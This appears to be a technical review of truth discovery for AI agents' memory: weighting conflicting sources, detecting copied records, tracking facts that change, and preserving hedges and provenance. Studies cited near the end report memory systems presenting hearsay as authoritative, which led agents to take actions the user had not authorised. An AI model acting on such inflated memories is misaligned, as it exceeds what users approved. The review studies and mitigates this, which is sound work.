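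The formula gives an agent a useful warning, but the agent needs questions with known answers to measure φ. It can't measure φ from agreement alone, because two highly accurate channels agree on nearly everything even if they share no errors.

### Can patterns of agreement correct the weights?

*Beyond Majority Voting* relies on how often each pair of models gives each combination of answers, which an agent can count without an answer key. One of its methods searches for the accuracies that best reproduce these counts, then applies log-odds weights. This is similar to the formula that recovers three accuracies from three agreement rates.

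Its other main method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, starts with the number of votes for an answer. It then subtracts the number expected if each model had answered differently, using the pairwise counts to predict how the others would have voted. For yes/no questions, this reduces to a weighted vote in which a model's weight is 1 plus its average agreement score with the other models. The agreement score for two models is the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

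With four strong models, fitting the accuracies raised the share of correct answers from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 72.2% to 73.7% on questions about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On exam questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, fitting the accuracies gave the right answer 24.8% of the time, compared with 18.7% for Inverse Surprising Popularity and 17.2% for majority voting. The gains were small, and most of the shared mistakes remained.

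These methods use correlation to find good models, assuming that models agree because they are right. Copying breaks this assumption because copies agree even when they are wrong. In the reworked example, Inverse Surprising Popularity gives A and B a weight of 1.4 each and C, D and E a weight of 1.6 each. The copies therefore win on facts 7 through 10 with a total weight of 4.8 against 2.8, a larger margin than in a plain vote. The main theorems assume conditional independence. An extension allows for all models doing worse on harder questions, but not for models sharing particular mistakes.

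*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces that assumption with a model that includes interactions between pairs of voters. The log-odds of an answer then generally depend on which voters agree with each other, as well as on how each one voted. The paper proves that in some cases where every voter is better than random, a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many voters are added, while the error of the best method for the true model falls to zero. *CARE* instead models the shared influence directly, such as a preference for long answers that affects several models' scores. But an agent must estimate the dependence before it can correct for it, and a small table of claims provides little data for that.

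### Grouping memories by their evidence

An agent may be able to detect copying directly if it records where each memory came from. In *Beyond Memory Majority*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built CAMA, a system for memories that several agents share. When one agent summarises another's note, the store gains a second record but no new evidence. If the false majority then decides an answer and an agent saves that answer, the store gains a third record.

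CAMA retrieves ten records for a question and has a language model list the possible answers. A neural network then distributes the records over at most six evidence slots, each meant to hold one independent piece of evidence. The assignment is soft, so a record can belong 70% to one slot and 30% to another. Provenance, meaning where a record came from and how it was derived, makes it easier for the network to group related records but does not force it to. Two notes from the same meeting may repeat each other on one question but supply separate evidence on another.

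The presence of a slot, e, is the largest share that any record has in it. A slot with ten copies is therefore no more present than a slot with one clear record. Dividing each e by their total gives shares p that add up to 1, and the effective number of sources is

N = ( Σⱼ pⱼ^α )^(1/(1 − α))

Lin and colleagues set α = 2, which simplifies this to N = 1 ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ². Three fully present slots give N = 3. Two slots with presences of 1 and 0.5 have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, so N = 1.8.

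The web page, the e-mail and the other agent's note that give 14 May as the trade fair's opening day might all go back to one old newsletter. If the network detects this, their three records share one slot, while the user's message and the calendar entry, which give 12 May, have one each. The date 14 May then trails by one to two instead of leading by three to two.

To choose an answer, CAMA scores each candidate answer. For each slot, it averages how strongly the records support the candidate, then multiplies that average by the slot's presence and by a reliability weight. The candidate's score is the sum across slots. The reliability weight depends on whether the records are direct observations, what type of source they came from and how reliable the agent that wrote them has been. CAMA takes the agent's past reliability as an input, so it doesn't replace truth discovery as a way to estimate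 reliability.

CAMA can also take up to three steps to gather more evidence before it answers. It can search again with a different query, or trace a record to its parent, the memory an agent derived it from. If several records turn out to have the same parent, the network regroups them and N may fall. CAMA may stop once N is high enough and one answer is clearly ahead. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train CAMA to choose its steps, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a small penalty for each extra step.

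CAMA was tested on three sets of questions about long-term memory, with copies of some records and new independent records added. In some cases, correlated records for a wrong answer outnumbered the records for the correct one. The table shows how often several methods still found the correct answer, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model. MADAM-RAG, in which several agents debate conflicting documents, was the best of the existing methods.

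| Method | MemoryAgentBench | LongMemEval | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 33.5% | 31.8% | 28.7% |
| MADAM-RAG | 60.7% | 58.2% | 53.9% |
| CAMA | 71.2% | 67.4% | 62.1% |

On MemoryAgentBench, adding copies of existing records changed CAMA's answer in 7.8% of cases and majority voting's answer in 44.8%. CAMA used 14,600 tokens per question, about half as many as MADAM-RAG but more than four times as many as giving the retrieved records to the model.

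Lin and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. On MemoryAgentBench, the 71.2% fell to

- 48.2% without evidence slots
- 63.4% without provenance as a guide to grouping
- 64.8% without tracing to parents
- 65.9% with a fixed rule for choosing steps
- 66.7% without further searches

Grouping the records matters most, but further searches matter more for another kind of question, where the first search missed some of the independent evidence. CAMA answered 36.2% of those questions correctly with further searches and 15.3% without them.

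These tests suited the system better than an office assistant's memory would. Lin and colleagues made the correlated records themselves by paraphrasing and summarising existing ones, and recorded the provenance of every copy. They also trained CAMA on questions with known answers, and used the provenance links to teach it which records belong together. The 63.4% result without provenance as a guide is encouraging, but that version could still trace records to their parents. An assistant that had never recorded provenance could only search again, and would have to recognise copies from their content.

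## How should trust change when facts and sources change?

The methods described so far assume that a fact keeps one value and a source keeps one accuracy. In an agent's memory, both can change. Suppose the user told the office assistant in January that the supplier's contact was Osei, and an e-mail in May names Marsh. The user may have been wrong, in which case the assistant should trust the user a little less. Osei may have been the contact in January and left since, in which case the assistant should trust both sources as much as before. Or the e-mail channel may have become less reliable, perhaps because the sender now copies from an outdated list. The assistant should then doubt the channel's new claims, but not those from last year.

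A single conflict fits all three explanations, but other claims can help distinguish them. If the calendar and the other agent's notes also switch from Osei to Marsh within a few weeks, the contact has probably changed. If the e-mail channel starts to conflict with the other sources on many unrelated facts at once, the channel has probably changed.

### Old reports that look like errors

Suppose the user correctly told the assistant ten facts in January, and four have changed by June, when three other channels correctly report all ten. A method that assumes facts never change picks the June values and counts the user's four outdated values as errors. With the same smoothing as before, the user gets an accuracy of 7/12 and a weight of 0.34, while each of the other channels gets 11/12 and 2.40, although nobody has made a mistake. If the user reports in July that an eleventh fact has changed,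 any one of those channels that still has the old value outweighs the user's report.

The assistant could add dates to its facts, so that the contact in January and the contact in June have separate rows in the table. The user would then keep a perfect record. But channels rarely report on the same fact in the same month, so most rows would have only one claim. The assistant would also still need to know how long each claim stays true.

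### Estimating when a fact changed

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, treat a fact as a history of values and estimate when it changed and to what. They replace a source's single accuracy with three measures:

- coverage, the share of changes that the source picks up
- exactness, 1 minus the share of occasions on which it switches to a wrong value
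- freshness, F(Δ), the share of the changes it picks up that it reports within a time Δ

One of their invented sources lists the employer of the database researcher DeWitt, who was at Wisconsin until 2008 and then moved to Microsoft. The source lists Washington in 2003, removes the entry in 2005 and lists Wisconsin in 2007. These three updates and DeWitt's move divide the timeline into five intervals. At the start of four intervals, the source lists the wrong employer or none. It ends one of those four with a correct update, so its coverage is 1/4. It ends two of the five intervals with a wrong update, so its exactness is 3/5. Missing the move to Microsoft lowers its coverage but not its exactness.

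To reconstruct a history, the program picks the most probable starting value. It then looks for the date and value of the next change that best explain the sources' updates, and continues until adding another change no longer helps. For each possible change, it multiplies one factor per source, where E is the source's exactness, C its coverage and m the number of possible wrong values:

| What the source did | Factor |
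|---|---|
| Reported the new value after the change | E × C × probability of that delay |
| Has not updated | E × (1 − C × F(time since the change)) |
| Reported another value, or the new value too early | (1 − E) ÷ m, spread over the period |

If nothing has changed, a source that stays silent contributes a factor of E. Its silence therefore multiplies the odds of a change by 1 − C × F. Suppose two channels each pick up 90% of changes (C = 0.9), but one reports 90% of those within a week (F = 0.9) and the other only 10% (F = 0.1). A week of silence from the quick channel multiplies the odds that the contact changed a week ago by 0.19. The same silence from the slow channel multiplies them by 0.91, so it is almost no evidence against a change.

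The measures and the histories depend on each other, so the program alternates between estimating them. It also estimates when one source copied another. A source that adopts a value after it has stopped being true may well have copied it, but a late update alone does not show copying, since the source may just be slow.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 5,269 Manhattan restaurants, using listings collected weekly from 12 websites for two months. The sites differed far more in how quickly they recorded changes than in how often they made errors. Exactness ranged from 0.90 to 0.996, and freshness from 0.10 to 0.93. The researchers telephoned the 467 restaurants that at least one site had removed and found that 280 had closed. A weekly majority vote found 93% of these closures, but 30% of the restaurants it marked as closed were still open. It also counted only 1,192 of the 5,269 restaurants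 as ever having existed, because most were listed on only a few sites. The full method found 87% of the closures with 14% false alarms, and counted 5,186 restaurants as having existed. These figures leave out any closed restaurant that no site had removed.

An agent needs each channel's history of updates to use this method. A memory system that overwrites old values destroys that history.

### Keeping a running record of each source

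*On the Discovery of Evolving Truth* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2015) deals with numbers that keep changing, such as temperatures. As in the Gaussian Truth Model, a source's weight is its number of claims divided by the sum of its squared errors. The program stores these two totals for each source. When new claims arrive, it estimates the new truths with the old weights, measures each source's errors and updates both totals, so it never rereads old data.

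To let reliability change, the program multiplies old counts and old errors by a decay factor γ, between 0 and 1, in every period:

wₛ = ( A + Σₜ γ^(T−t) × nₜ ) ÷ ( B + Σₜ γ^(T−t) × eₜ )

Here T is the current period, nₜ is the number of claims the source made in period t, eₜ is the sum of their squared errors times a constant, and A and B are small starting amounts that represent a prior belief. If a source stops making claims, both sums shrink towards zero and its weight gradually returns to A ÷ B, the weight of an unknown source.

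A second addition, smoothing over time, treats each fact's previous value as one more source with a fixed weight. The table shows the average absolute error for temperature forecasts in 88 US cities, market values of 1,000 stocks and times of 1,200 flights, each in its own unit.

| Method | Temperatures | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the sources | 4.99 | 0.94 | 8.26 |
| Running totals only | 3.77 | 0.93 | 6.51 |
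| With decay | 3.76 | 0.91 | 6.38 |
| With smoothing over time | 3.72 | 0.16 | 6.30 |
| With both | 3.71 | 0.15 | 6.23 |

Decay alone reduced the error by at most about 2%. The sources' measured reliability fluctuated around a steady level, so there was little lasting change to track. The best γ was close to 1 for temperatures, close to 0 for stocks and in between for flights. The large gain on stocks came from smoothing, which worked because a company's market value today is usually close to yesterday's. Smoothing helps less with a supplier's contact person, because names such as Osei and Marsh can't be averaged.

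### How quickly to forget

Suppose a channel makes 200 correct reports and then only false ones, and the agent detects every error. If all reports count equally, the estimated accuracy after n errors is 200 ÷ (200 + n), so it takes 200 errors to bring the estimate down to one half.

Now let the agent multiply the weight of every old report by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives. The weights of a long record add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the newest report makes up a tenth of the estimate:

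new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (1 if the report was correct, 0 if it was wrong)

After n errors the estimate is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.53 after six errors and 0.48 after seven. But the estimate recovers just as fast. Seven correct reports raise a channel's estimate from 0 to 0.52, however many false reports came before, and an adversary could supply those seven on purpose.

Fast forgetting also makes the estimate less precise, because it is based on fewer reports. The last column below gives the standard error after 200 reports for a channel that is always 90% accurate.

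| Discount per new report | Errors until the estimate is below one half | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 201 | 2.1 points |
| 0.99 | 63 | 2.4 points |
| 0.95 | 14 | 4.8 points |
| 0.9 | 7 | 6.9 points |

A discount of 0.99 looks like a good compromise here, since it cuts the delay by more than two thirds with little loss of precision. But 63 errors is a lot if one of them is a bank account number. A system that estimates reliability in advance and never updates it would not react to the change at all.

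These counts include only errors that something contradicts, because the agent doesn't detect the others. Suppose the false channel is the only source for nine in ten of its claims. Truth discovery counts a claim without a rival as correct, so the channel's estimated accuracy settles at about 90% even though every claim is false. Changing the forgetting rate does not fix this. If the agent scores only claims that another source has also addressed, the estimate falls, but the channel makes about 70 false claims before seven are contradicted.

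The channels that contradict a false one must also outvote it. With smoothing, 200 correct reports out of 200 give the false channel a weight of ln 201 = 5.30 on yes/no facts. Two honest channels with 180 correct reports out of 200 have 2.15 each, or 4.31 together. If they contradict the false channel, they lose the vote and the method counts the errors against them. Discounting by 0.9 prevents this because it limits how much weight a channel can build up. The false channel then starts with only 2.40, and the two honest ones outvote it with about 1.61 each, or 3.22 together.

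### Retrieving the update and ignoring it

An agent that answers with an outdated value may have failed to retrieve the newer record, or it may have retrieved both and chosen the wrong one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures using FactConsolidation, a task from MemoryAgentBench. The memory is a list of numbered statements, and the prompt includes the rule that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. When Qwen2.5-7B read up to 512 tokens of retrieved statements instead of 64, its accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was included every time.

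They then gave two models only four statements for each of 74 questions. With the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated one reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in all 50 new errors the models gave the outdated value. The models' own knowledge may explain part of the effect, because the outdated values in this task are often true in the real world (for example, Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*) and the newer ones are invented.

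The conflicts in *STALE* are less obvious. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later but doesn't mention cycling. Each of the 400 scenarios includes a direct question about the old information, a request that wrongly assumes it is still true, and a practical task that depends on the change. When both messages concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the outdated memory 92% of the time when asked directly, but only 30% when the request assumed the memory was still true.

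On direct questions, the memory system LightMem retrieved the newer evidence in 77.5% of cases but still answered 56.1% of those wrong. These errors made up about 43% of all cases, and the total failure rate was 63%, so about seven in ten failures happened after successful retrieval. The failures began when the newer evidence arrived. LightMem's three closest matches included the outdated memory 60.5% of the time, but it judged only 3.3% of those memories to need an update.

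CUPMEM, a prototype from the same paper, makes this judgement more carefully when it stores new evidence. It marks old memories as active or stale, and marks the current value as unknown if the old one no longer holds and nothing has replaced it. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the model still passed fewer than half of the practical tasks. Newer systems do much better. *TRACE* (2026) reports 89% and 91% on the practical tasks with a Gemini model, for two groups of 64 conflicts in which a change in one attribute invalidates another.

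### What timestamps can settle

If every record has a correct date and the question asks for the current value, choosing the newest matching record works well. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had GPT-4o-mini list all the retrieved statements that matched a FactConsolidation question, and then had a program pick the newest. This was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% when the model answered directly from the same retrieved statements. With the longest history, the figures were 82% and 61%. Most of the gain came from making the list first, since accuracy was still 76.0% when a model, rather than the program, picked the newest item from such a list.

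On 45 questions about updated facts in long chats, the newest-value rule got 26 right and the direct method got 29. One question the rule missed was about the user's previous status. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may still be valid as a historical record, so an agent should keep it and mark it as outdated.

FactConsolidation defines the newest statement as the true one, so it cannot test whether newer claims deserve more trust. *FadeMem* (2026) builds the same preference for newer claims into an agent's memory. When two records contradict each other, it weakens the older one by a factor that depends on their difference in age but not on the reliability of either source.

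Some conflicting reports have no useful dates. *MoM* (2026) describes a test with 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and a later check established the correct one. Until the check, a store that keeps only the last report is right half the time and has no record of the conflict. The MoM system kept both reports and marked them as disputed. After the check, it gave the right location 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept the raw reports and left the model to resolve the conflict. The rules in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also leave some disputes open. In two tests, they made 67.8% and 45.3% fewer wrong overwrites than keeping the newest value, but they resolved fewer cases.

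Misleading dates are a harder problem. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 150 tasks in which an authoritative tool supplied the right value. For example, the calendar might show Room B while an outdated stored note listed Room A. The largest model never followed a plain outdated note, but it always followed the note when cues such as a newer date made it look current. The smallest model followed the plain note 19% of the time and the note with these cues 63% of the time.

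Hu and Ramachandran also varied the cues separately. Dating the note later than the tool's value raised reliance on the note by 56 percentage points in the largest model and 26 in the smallest. Attributing the note to an official source added only 11 to 14 points at any model size. A one-day difference in dates was enough to increase reliance, and the larger models were more easily misled by the dates even though they read them more accurately.

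The other agent's note about the trade fair creates the same problem, because it was filed on Wednesday but taken from an old newsletter. An agent therefore needs to store both when a record arrived and when somebody last observed its value to be true. In another comparison, Hu and Ramachandran labelled each item with its origin and date, which raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95% and the smallest model's from 49% to 79%. Removing the outdated item beforehand brought all four models' accuracy to between 95% and 100%, but the researchers knew which item was outdated.

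## Can an agent's memory be turned into the data these methods need?

Truth discovery starts from a table of facts, sources and values, but an agent's memory is mostly text. Suppose that in late March a colleague called Dana sends the office assistant's user this e-mail: "An events website has the fair opening on 14 May. I think registration closes on 3/4. No idea who is running our stand." The assistant could turn it into two claims and a gap:

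| Fact | Value | Source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day of the fair | 14 May | events website, quoted by Dana | firm |
| Last day to register | 3 April | Dana | hedged |
| Person running the stand | – | – | – |

To turn its memory into data for these methods, the assistant must find each fact and its value, recognise different wordings of the same value, notice when a source makes no claim, and record where each claim came from.

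### Extracting claims and matching values

Language models are good at splitting text into claims. With Claimify, a method from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), 99% of the extracted claims followed from the source text. Claimify also flags passages that have several plausible readings when the context doesn't show which is right. In Dana's e-mail, 3/4 could mean 3 April or 4 March, but 4 March has already passed, so the context points to 3 April.

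The assistant then has to decide which values mean the same thing. If it treats "Osei" and "Ms Osei in the sales office" as different contacts, two sources that agree will appear to conflict, and the estimated reliability of at least one will fall. If it merges two people called Osei, it will record agreement between sources that named different people.

A fixed list of answers avoids most of these problems. In Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky's simulation of personal records, GPT-5.4 read each of a person's five records and picked one of the listed answers to each question, or "null" if the record didn't answer it. Its choices matched the underlying data 93% of the time. Because of the mismatches, the accuracy of the best method for combining the records fell from 82.3% to 80.3%.

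A null is different from a negative answer. Dana's "no idea" is a null, but "nobody is running our stand" would be a claim that other sources could contradict. If the assistant stored "no idea" as a value, it would later count an error against Dana on a question Dana never answered.

Extraction is harder when a memory system must also decide what is worth storing. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems on HaluMem, a set of long conversations from 20 users with 14,948 items to remember. Mem0 captured 43% of the items and Supermemory 42%, and both scored about 61% for extraction accuracy. The new system, TRUSTMEM, captured 57% and scored 68% for accuracy. The two studies used different data and models, which could also help explain the gap between their results. Still, an agent would probably do best to start with a short list of recurring questions, such as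 meeting times, deadlines and contact people.

### Whose claim is it?

The opening day in Dana's e-mail came from an events website. If the assistant's web search found 14 May on the same site, the table at the beginning of this report counted one source twice, once under "Web" and once under "E-mail".

The distinction also determines which source the assistant trusts less when the date turns out to be wrong. It should blame the website, unless Dana misquoted it. If it blames the e-mail channel, it will trust the fair's organiser less because of a mistake on an unrelated website, and if it blames Dana, it could penalise someone who quoted the site correctly.

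A narrower definition of a source is more precise but leaves less data for each estimate. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) had this problem in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, where 74% of the more than two billion web pages supplied fewer than five facts. They first treated each type of fact on each page as a separate source. If a source had fewer than five facts, they merged it with those for the same type of fact on the same website, and if that was still too few, with the rest of the website. For example, a site with two birth dates, two birthplaces and two genders becomes one source with six facts.

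An agent could do the same with its own levels, starting with Dana's claims about deadlines, then falling back on all of Dana's claims, and then on all e-mail from colleagues. It would then estimate the reliability of Dana's first few claims from that of similar senders.

### Separating a source's errors from a reader's errors

Dong and colleagues used 16 programs, called extractors, to pull triples such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA) from web pages. According to their earlier work, extractors made far more errors than the websites did. A method that doesn't account for extraction errors will rate accurate websites as unreliable because an extractor misread them.

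Their model therefore has two hidden layers. One is the true value of each fact, as in ordinary truth discovery. The other is whether a page really contains the value that an extractor reported. Each extractor has a probability R of reporting a value that is on the page and a probability Q of reporting one that is not. The evidence that the page contains the value is the sum of

- ln( R ÷ Q ) for each extractor that reported it
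- ln( (1 − R) ÷ (1 − Q) ) for each extractor that did not

With even odds beforehand, the logistic function turns this sum into a probability.

In an example from the paper, five extractors process eight pages to find Obama's nationality. Four pages list the USA, two list Kenya and two don't list a nationality. Because of extraction errors, the output contains "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times, so the two values tie if a method treats each page-extractor pair as a source.

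The layered model breaks the tie by discarding extractors' misreadings. For example, on one of the pages that list Kenya, only a poor extractor reported "USA". Its report adds 0.4 to the evidence, but three better extractors didn't report "USA", which subtracts 4.6, 0.7 and 4.5. The total is −9.4, so the page almost certainly doesn't list the USA. With such misreadings discarded, four pages support the USA and two support Kenya. If each page is 60% accurate and there are ten possible wrong values, the probability of the USA is 99.5%.

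The model then estimates the accuracy of each website:

accuracy = Σ ( p × t ) ÷ Σ p

Here p is the probability that the site really contains a value, t is the probability that the value is true, and the sums run over all values that extractors reported from the site. A value that the site probably doesn't contain hardly affects the site's score. The program also re-estimates the extractors' error rates and repeats all the steps.

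Dong and colleagues applied the model to 2.8 billion triples and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They tested it on triples that they could check against Freebase, a public database of facts, or reject as impossible, such as one that gives an athlete's weight as more than 1,000 pounds. The table shows the average squared difference between the estimated probability that a triple is true and the right answer, which is 1 if the triple is true and 0 if it is false.

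| Method | Default starting values | Starting values from known facts |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Two layers | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| Two layers, small sources merged | 0.090 | 0.059 |

The second layer helped, but known facts helped more. Only 11.5% of the test triples were true, so giving every triple a probability of 11.5% would produce an error of about 0.10. Without known facts, the two-layer model did no better than that until it merged small sources. The gain from known facts may be somewhat inflated, because those facts and the test answers both came from Freebase.

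The website scores look more convincing. The researchers checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site. Fifteen popular gossip sites all fell in the lower half for accuracy. Of the sites that failed the check, 12 had got their high scores largely from trivial facts, such as that every film on a Hindi film site is in Hindi. A calendar could likewise get a high score from hundreds of routine weekly meetings, but those are weak evidence that it is right about a meeting somebody has just moved.

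An agent needs the same separation because a language model reads its e-mails and web pages. Suppose Dana is right 95% of the time and the model reads Dana's e-mails correctly 90% of the time. About 86% of the stored claims will be correct. The figure would be the same if Dana were right 90% of the time and the model 95%, so the agent can't tell from the stored claims alone which of them makes more errors. It needs to know because rereading an e-mail can fix the model's misreading but not Dana's mistake. Misreadings also distort comparisons between channels. A calendar tool that returns dates in fixed fields needs little interpretation, so it will seem more reliable than equally accurate e-mails.

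The layered model could separate the two kinds of error because several extractors read the same pages. An agent could likewise have a second model read a sample of its e-mails. But the layered model assumes that extractors err independently, and language models make many of the same mistakes, so the agent would still blame Dana for errors that came from both models misreading a passage in the same way.

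### What consolidation does to hedges and origins

Even a claim that the model read correctly can lose its hedge or its origin when the memory system rewrites it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave three systems casual remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted to admin". Mem0 and LangMem, which both rewrite conversations into short facts, turned these remarks into confident statements every time. A system that stored the original words never did. Zep, which keeps memories in a graph with dates, turned rumours into flat facts in 11 of 12 tests, but didn't do this to claims marked "probably" in any of 12.

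Kwon then tested how such rewriting affects decisions. Five models acted as an agent that grants or denies access, and their memory wrongly listed Alice as an administrator. When the memory stated this flatly, every model granted 81% of the requests. Attributing the statement to a user made a large difference for only one model, and attributing it to an invented "system of record" made none. When the statement included "probably", two models granted no requests and the others granted 24% to 40%. Adding "reportedly" had almost no effect on most models.

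If an agent stores a claim without its hedge, truth discovery will give a guess as much weight as a firm statement. Suppose Dana is right about 95% of firm claims and 60% of hedged ones. A single accuracy estimate will be too low for the firm claims and too high for the hedged ones. An agent that keeps the hedges can treat the two kinds of claims as coming from separate sources, although it will then have less data on each.

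When Kwon told the memory system's rewriting model to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty, wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. These were small tests with invented scenarios, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

The format of a note also affects whether doubt about a claim survives compression. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways, with the doubt either in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields for the claim, source, certainty and date. A model then compressed each note together with several others into 12 or 25 words. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived 30% of the time with labelled fields and 14% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived 56% and 41% of the time. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. The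 fields helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, when they barely helped Sonnet. An agent should therefore give each source's claim its own record instead of describing the disagreement in one note.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a claim's origin when a language model writes the claim into memory, in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They built 350 pairs of conversations, and both conversations in a pair contained the same claim. The user stated it in one, and it came from another source in the other, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven language models then wrote memories from the conversations, each with seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

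In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models stored some claims from elsewhere as if they had come from the user or a more authoritative source. In the remaining combination, the model stored no claims from elsewhere. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored only 8.2% properly. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, the share stored with too much authority rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement by the user cut that share to 9.9%.

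They also recovered lost origins. For each stored memory, a model picked the message that best supported it, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. The labels were right for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. In a test of the whole system, using the labels reduced actions that the user had not authorised from 59 out of 350 to none, while the number of tasks the agent completed properly hardly changed. The test measured whether actions were authorised, not whether memories were true, and the labels only distinguished between the user, the assistant and tools. To estimate reliability, an agent would also have to identify the particular colleague or website that each memory came from.

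Consolidation can also change the claim itself. One memory agent was given a text that placed Voltaire in the 18th century, but stored him as a 17th-century writer. TRUSTMEM trains memory agents to avoid such errors. During training, a second language model checks whether each proposed update leaves out important information, damages older memories or adds unsupported content. The agent learns to prefer the best-rated of several updates to the worst-rated. In tests by Yang, Paul and colleagues, 8.08% of the trained agent's updates left something out, 0.14% corrupted a fact and 0.01% invented one. The lowest rates among the other systems were about 13.5%, 0.7% and 0.02%. A language model judged these errors by criteria similar to those used in training, so the rates may be too favourable.

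### Memory systems that keep provenance

A memory system can avoid much of this loss by keeping the original text and linking every derived record to it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends treating each memory as evidence with an origin, a history of changes and conditions under which it remains valid. *MoM* keeps such a history in a ledger, separate from its record of what is currently valid.

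Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe a system that attaches three things to every item:

- its origin, such as a dialogue, a document or an inference
- the time the system created it, which never changes
- a pointer to the evidence, which leads back to the original message or file

The system stores these items in a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of curated notes. An answer may cite only items that the answering model has opened, and if those items don't support an answer, the model must decline to give one. New events don't overwrite old ones. By contrast, Zhu and Wu report that Mem0 loses a value's origin when it updates the value, and that Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them.

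Agent Zero Memory answered 95.6% of the questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, two tests of memory for long conversations. The best earlier systems had reached 94.9% and 92.5%, though under their own test conditions. Zhu and Wu didn't test the system without its provenance records, so the results don't show how much those records contributed. Truth discovery is meant to address two problems they left for future work: choosing between conflicting versions of a fact and making confidence scores match actual accuracy.

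The passages a memory cites may not include all the evidence for it. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memories that language models had written from long conversations. Nearly 60% of the memories that seemed unsupported by their cited passages had support elsewhere in the conversation. After this wider search, 17% to 21% of all the memories were still unsupported. Some of these combined true facts into a claim that nobody had made. For example, a memory might record that a user moved to Boston for a new job, when the user had mentioned the move and the job but never said that one was the reason for the other. If an agent attributes the combined claim to the user, an inference made by the memory system can lower the agent's estimate of the user's reliability.

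For the date given on the events website, the assistant should therefore store the value, the website as its source, Dana as the person who passed it on, the e-mail channel, and a link to the message. It also needs the date of the e-mail and, if known, of the web page. With these details, it can later correct a misreading or change the level at which it estimates reliability. It should keep them in separate fields, because models often ignore them in running text. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, agents acted without authority in 50.3% of cases when the memory omitted its source, 40.5% when the text mentioned the source, and 5.8% when a separate label stated what the memory could authorise.

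### Facts that don't fit the table

Even if an agent's records are perfect, much of what it remembers probably has only one source, and such facts provide no real evidence of how reliable that source is. Web data is sparse too. Dong and colleagues' extractors found just one triple on each of more than a billion pages. But facts about famous people often appear on several websites, while the time of a team's budget review appears on none. Of the 227 conflicts between sources that Yang, Xu and colleagues wrote for their test of personal memory, 54% involved only two sources and 10% involved four. Facts with two sources still help to measure how often those sources agree, but a small team's assistant may need a long time to collect enough of them.

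Splitting each channel by type of fact makes the shortage worse, but sometimes the agent has to do it. In the simulation by Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, people's daily self-reports overstated sleep and exercise but understated working hours. A single reliability score for the self-reports would hide both patterns. An agent with one user has few known answers to learn such patterns from. However, a developer could learn typical error rates for planners or calendars from many consenting users and give each agent those rates as a starting point.

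Other facts have no useful second source. If the user says they prefer an aisle seat, past bookings of other seats are weak evidence against it, because they partly reflect which seats were free. For a decision, such as which hotel to book, the correct answer is whatever the user says. An agent should leave such facts out of the table, because truth discovery counts a claim as correct if no other source contradicts it. A hundred stated preferences would then make the user seem more reliable about train times.

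Some conflicts have no single right answer. Of the 541 conflicts that Yang, Xu and colleagues wrote, 193 involve preferences that depend on the situation and 121 involve habits that keep changing, such as a sleep schedule the user keeps adopting and abandoning. An agent can handle many of the situational preferences by making the facts narrower, for example by splitting "preferred restaurant" into one row for client dinners and one for family dinners. This works only if the memory system stored the situation along with the preference. Changing habits are harder, because even a complete and accurate history may not show what the user will do next week.

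Sources can also conflict over authority rather than accuracy. In one case, a written policy requires people to file insurance claims individually, but somebody has mentioned an exception that allows them to file together. Both sources may have described the rules correctly in the past. The agent needs to find out whether the person who granted the exception had the authority to do so, which a reliability score doesn't measure.

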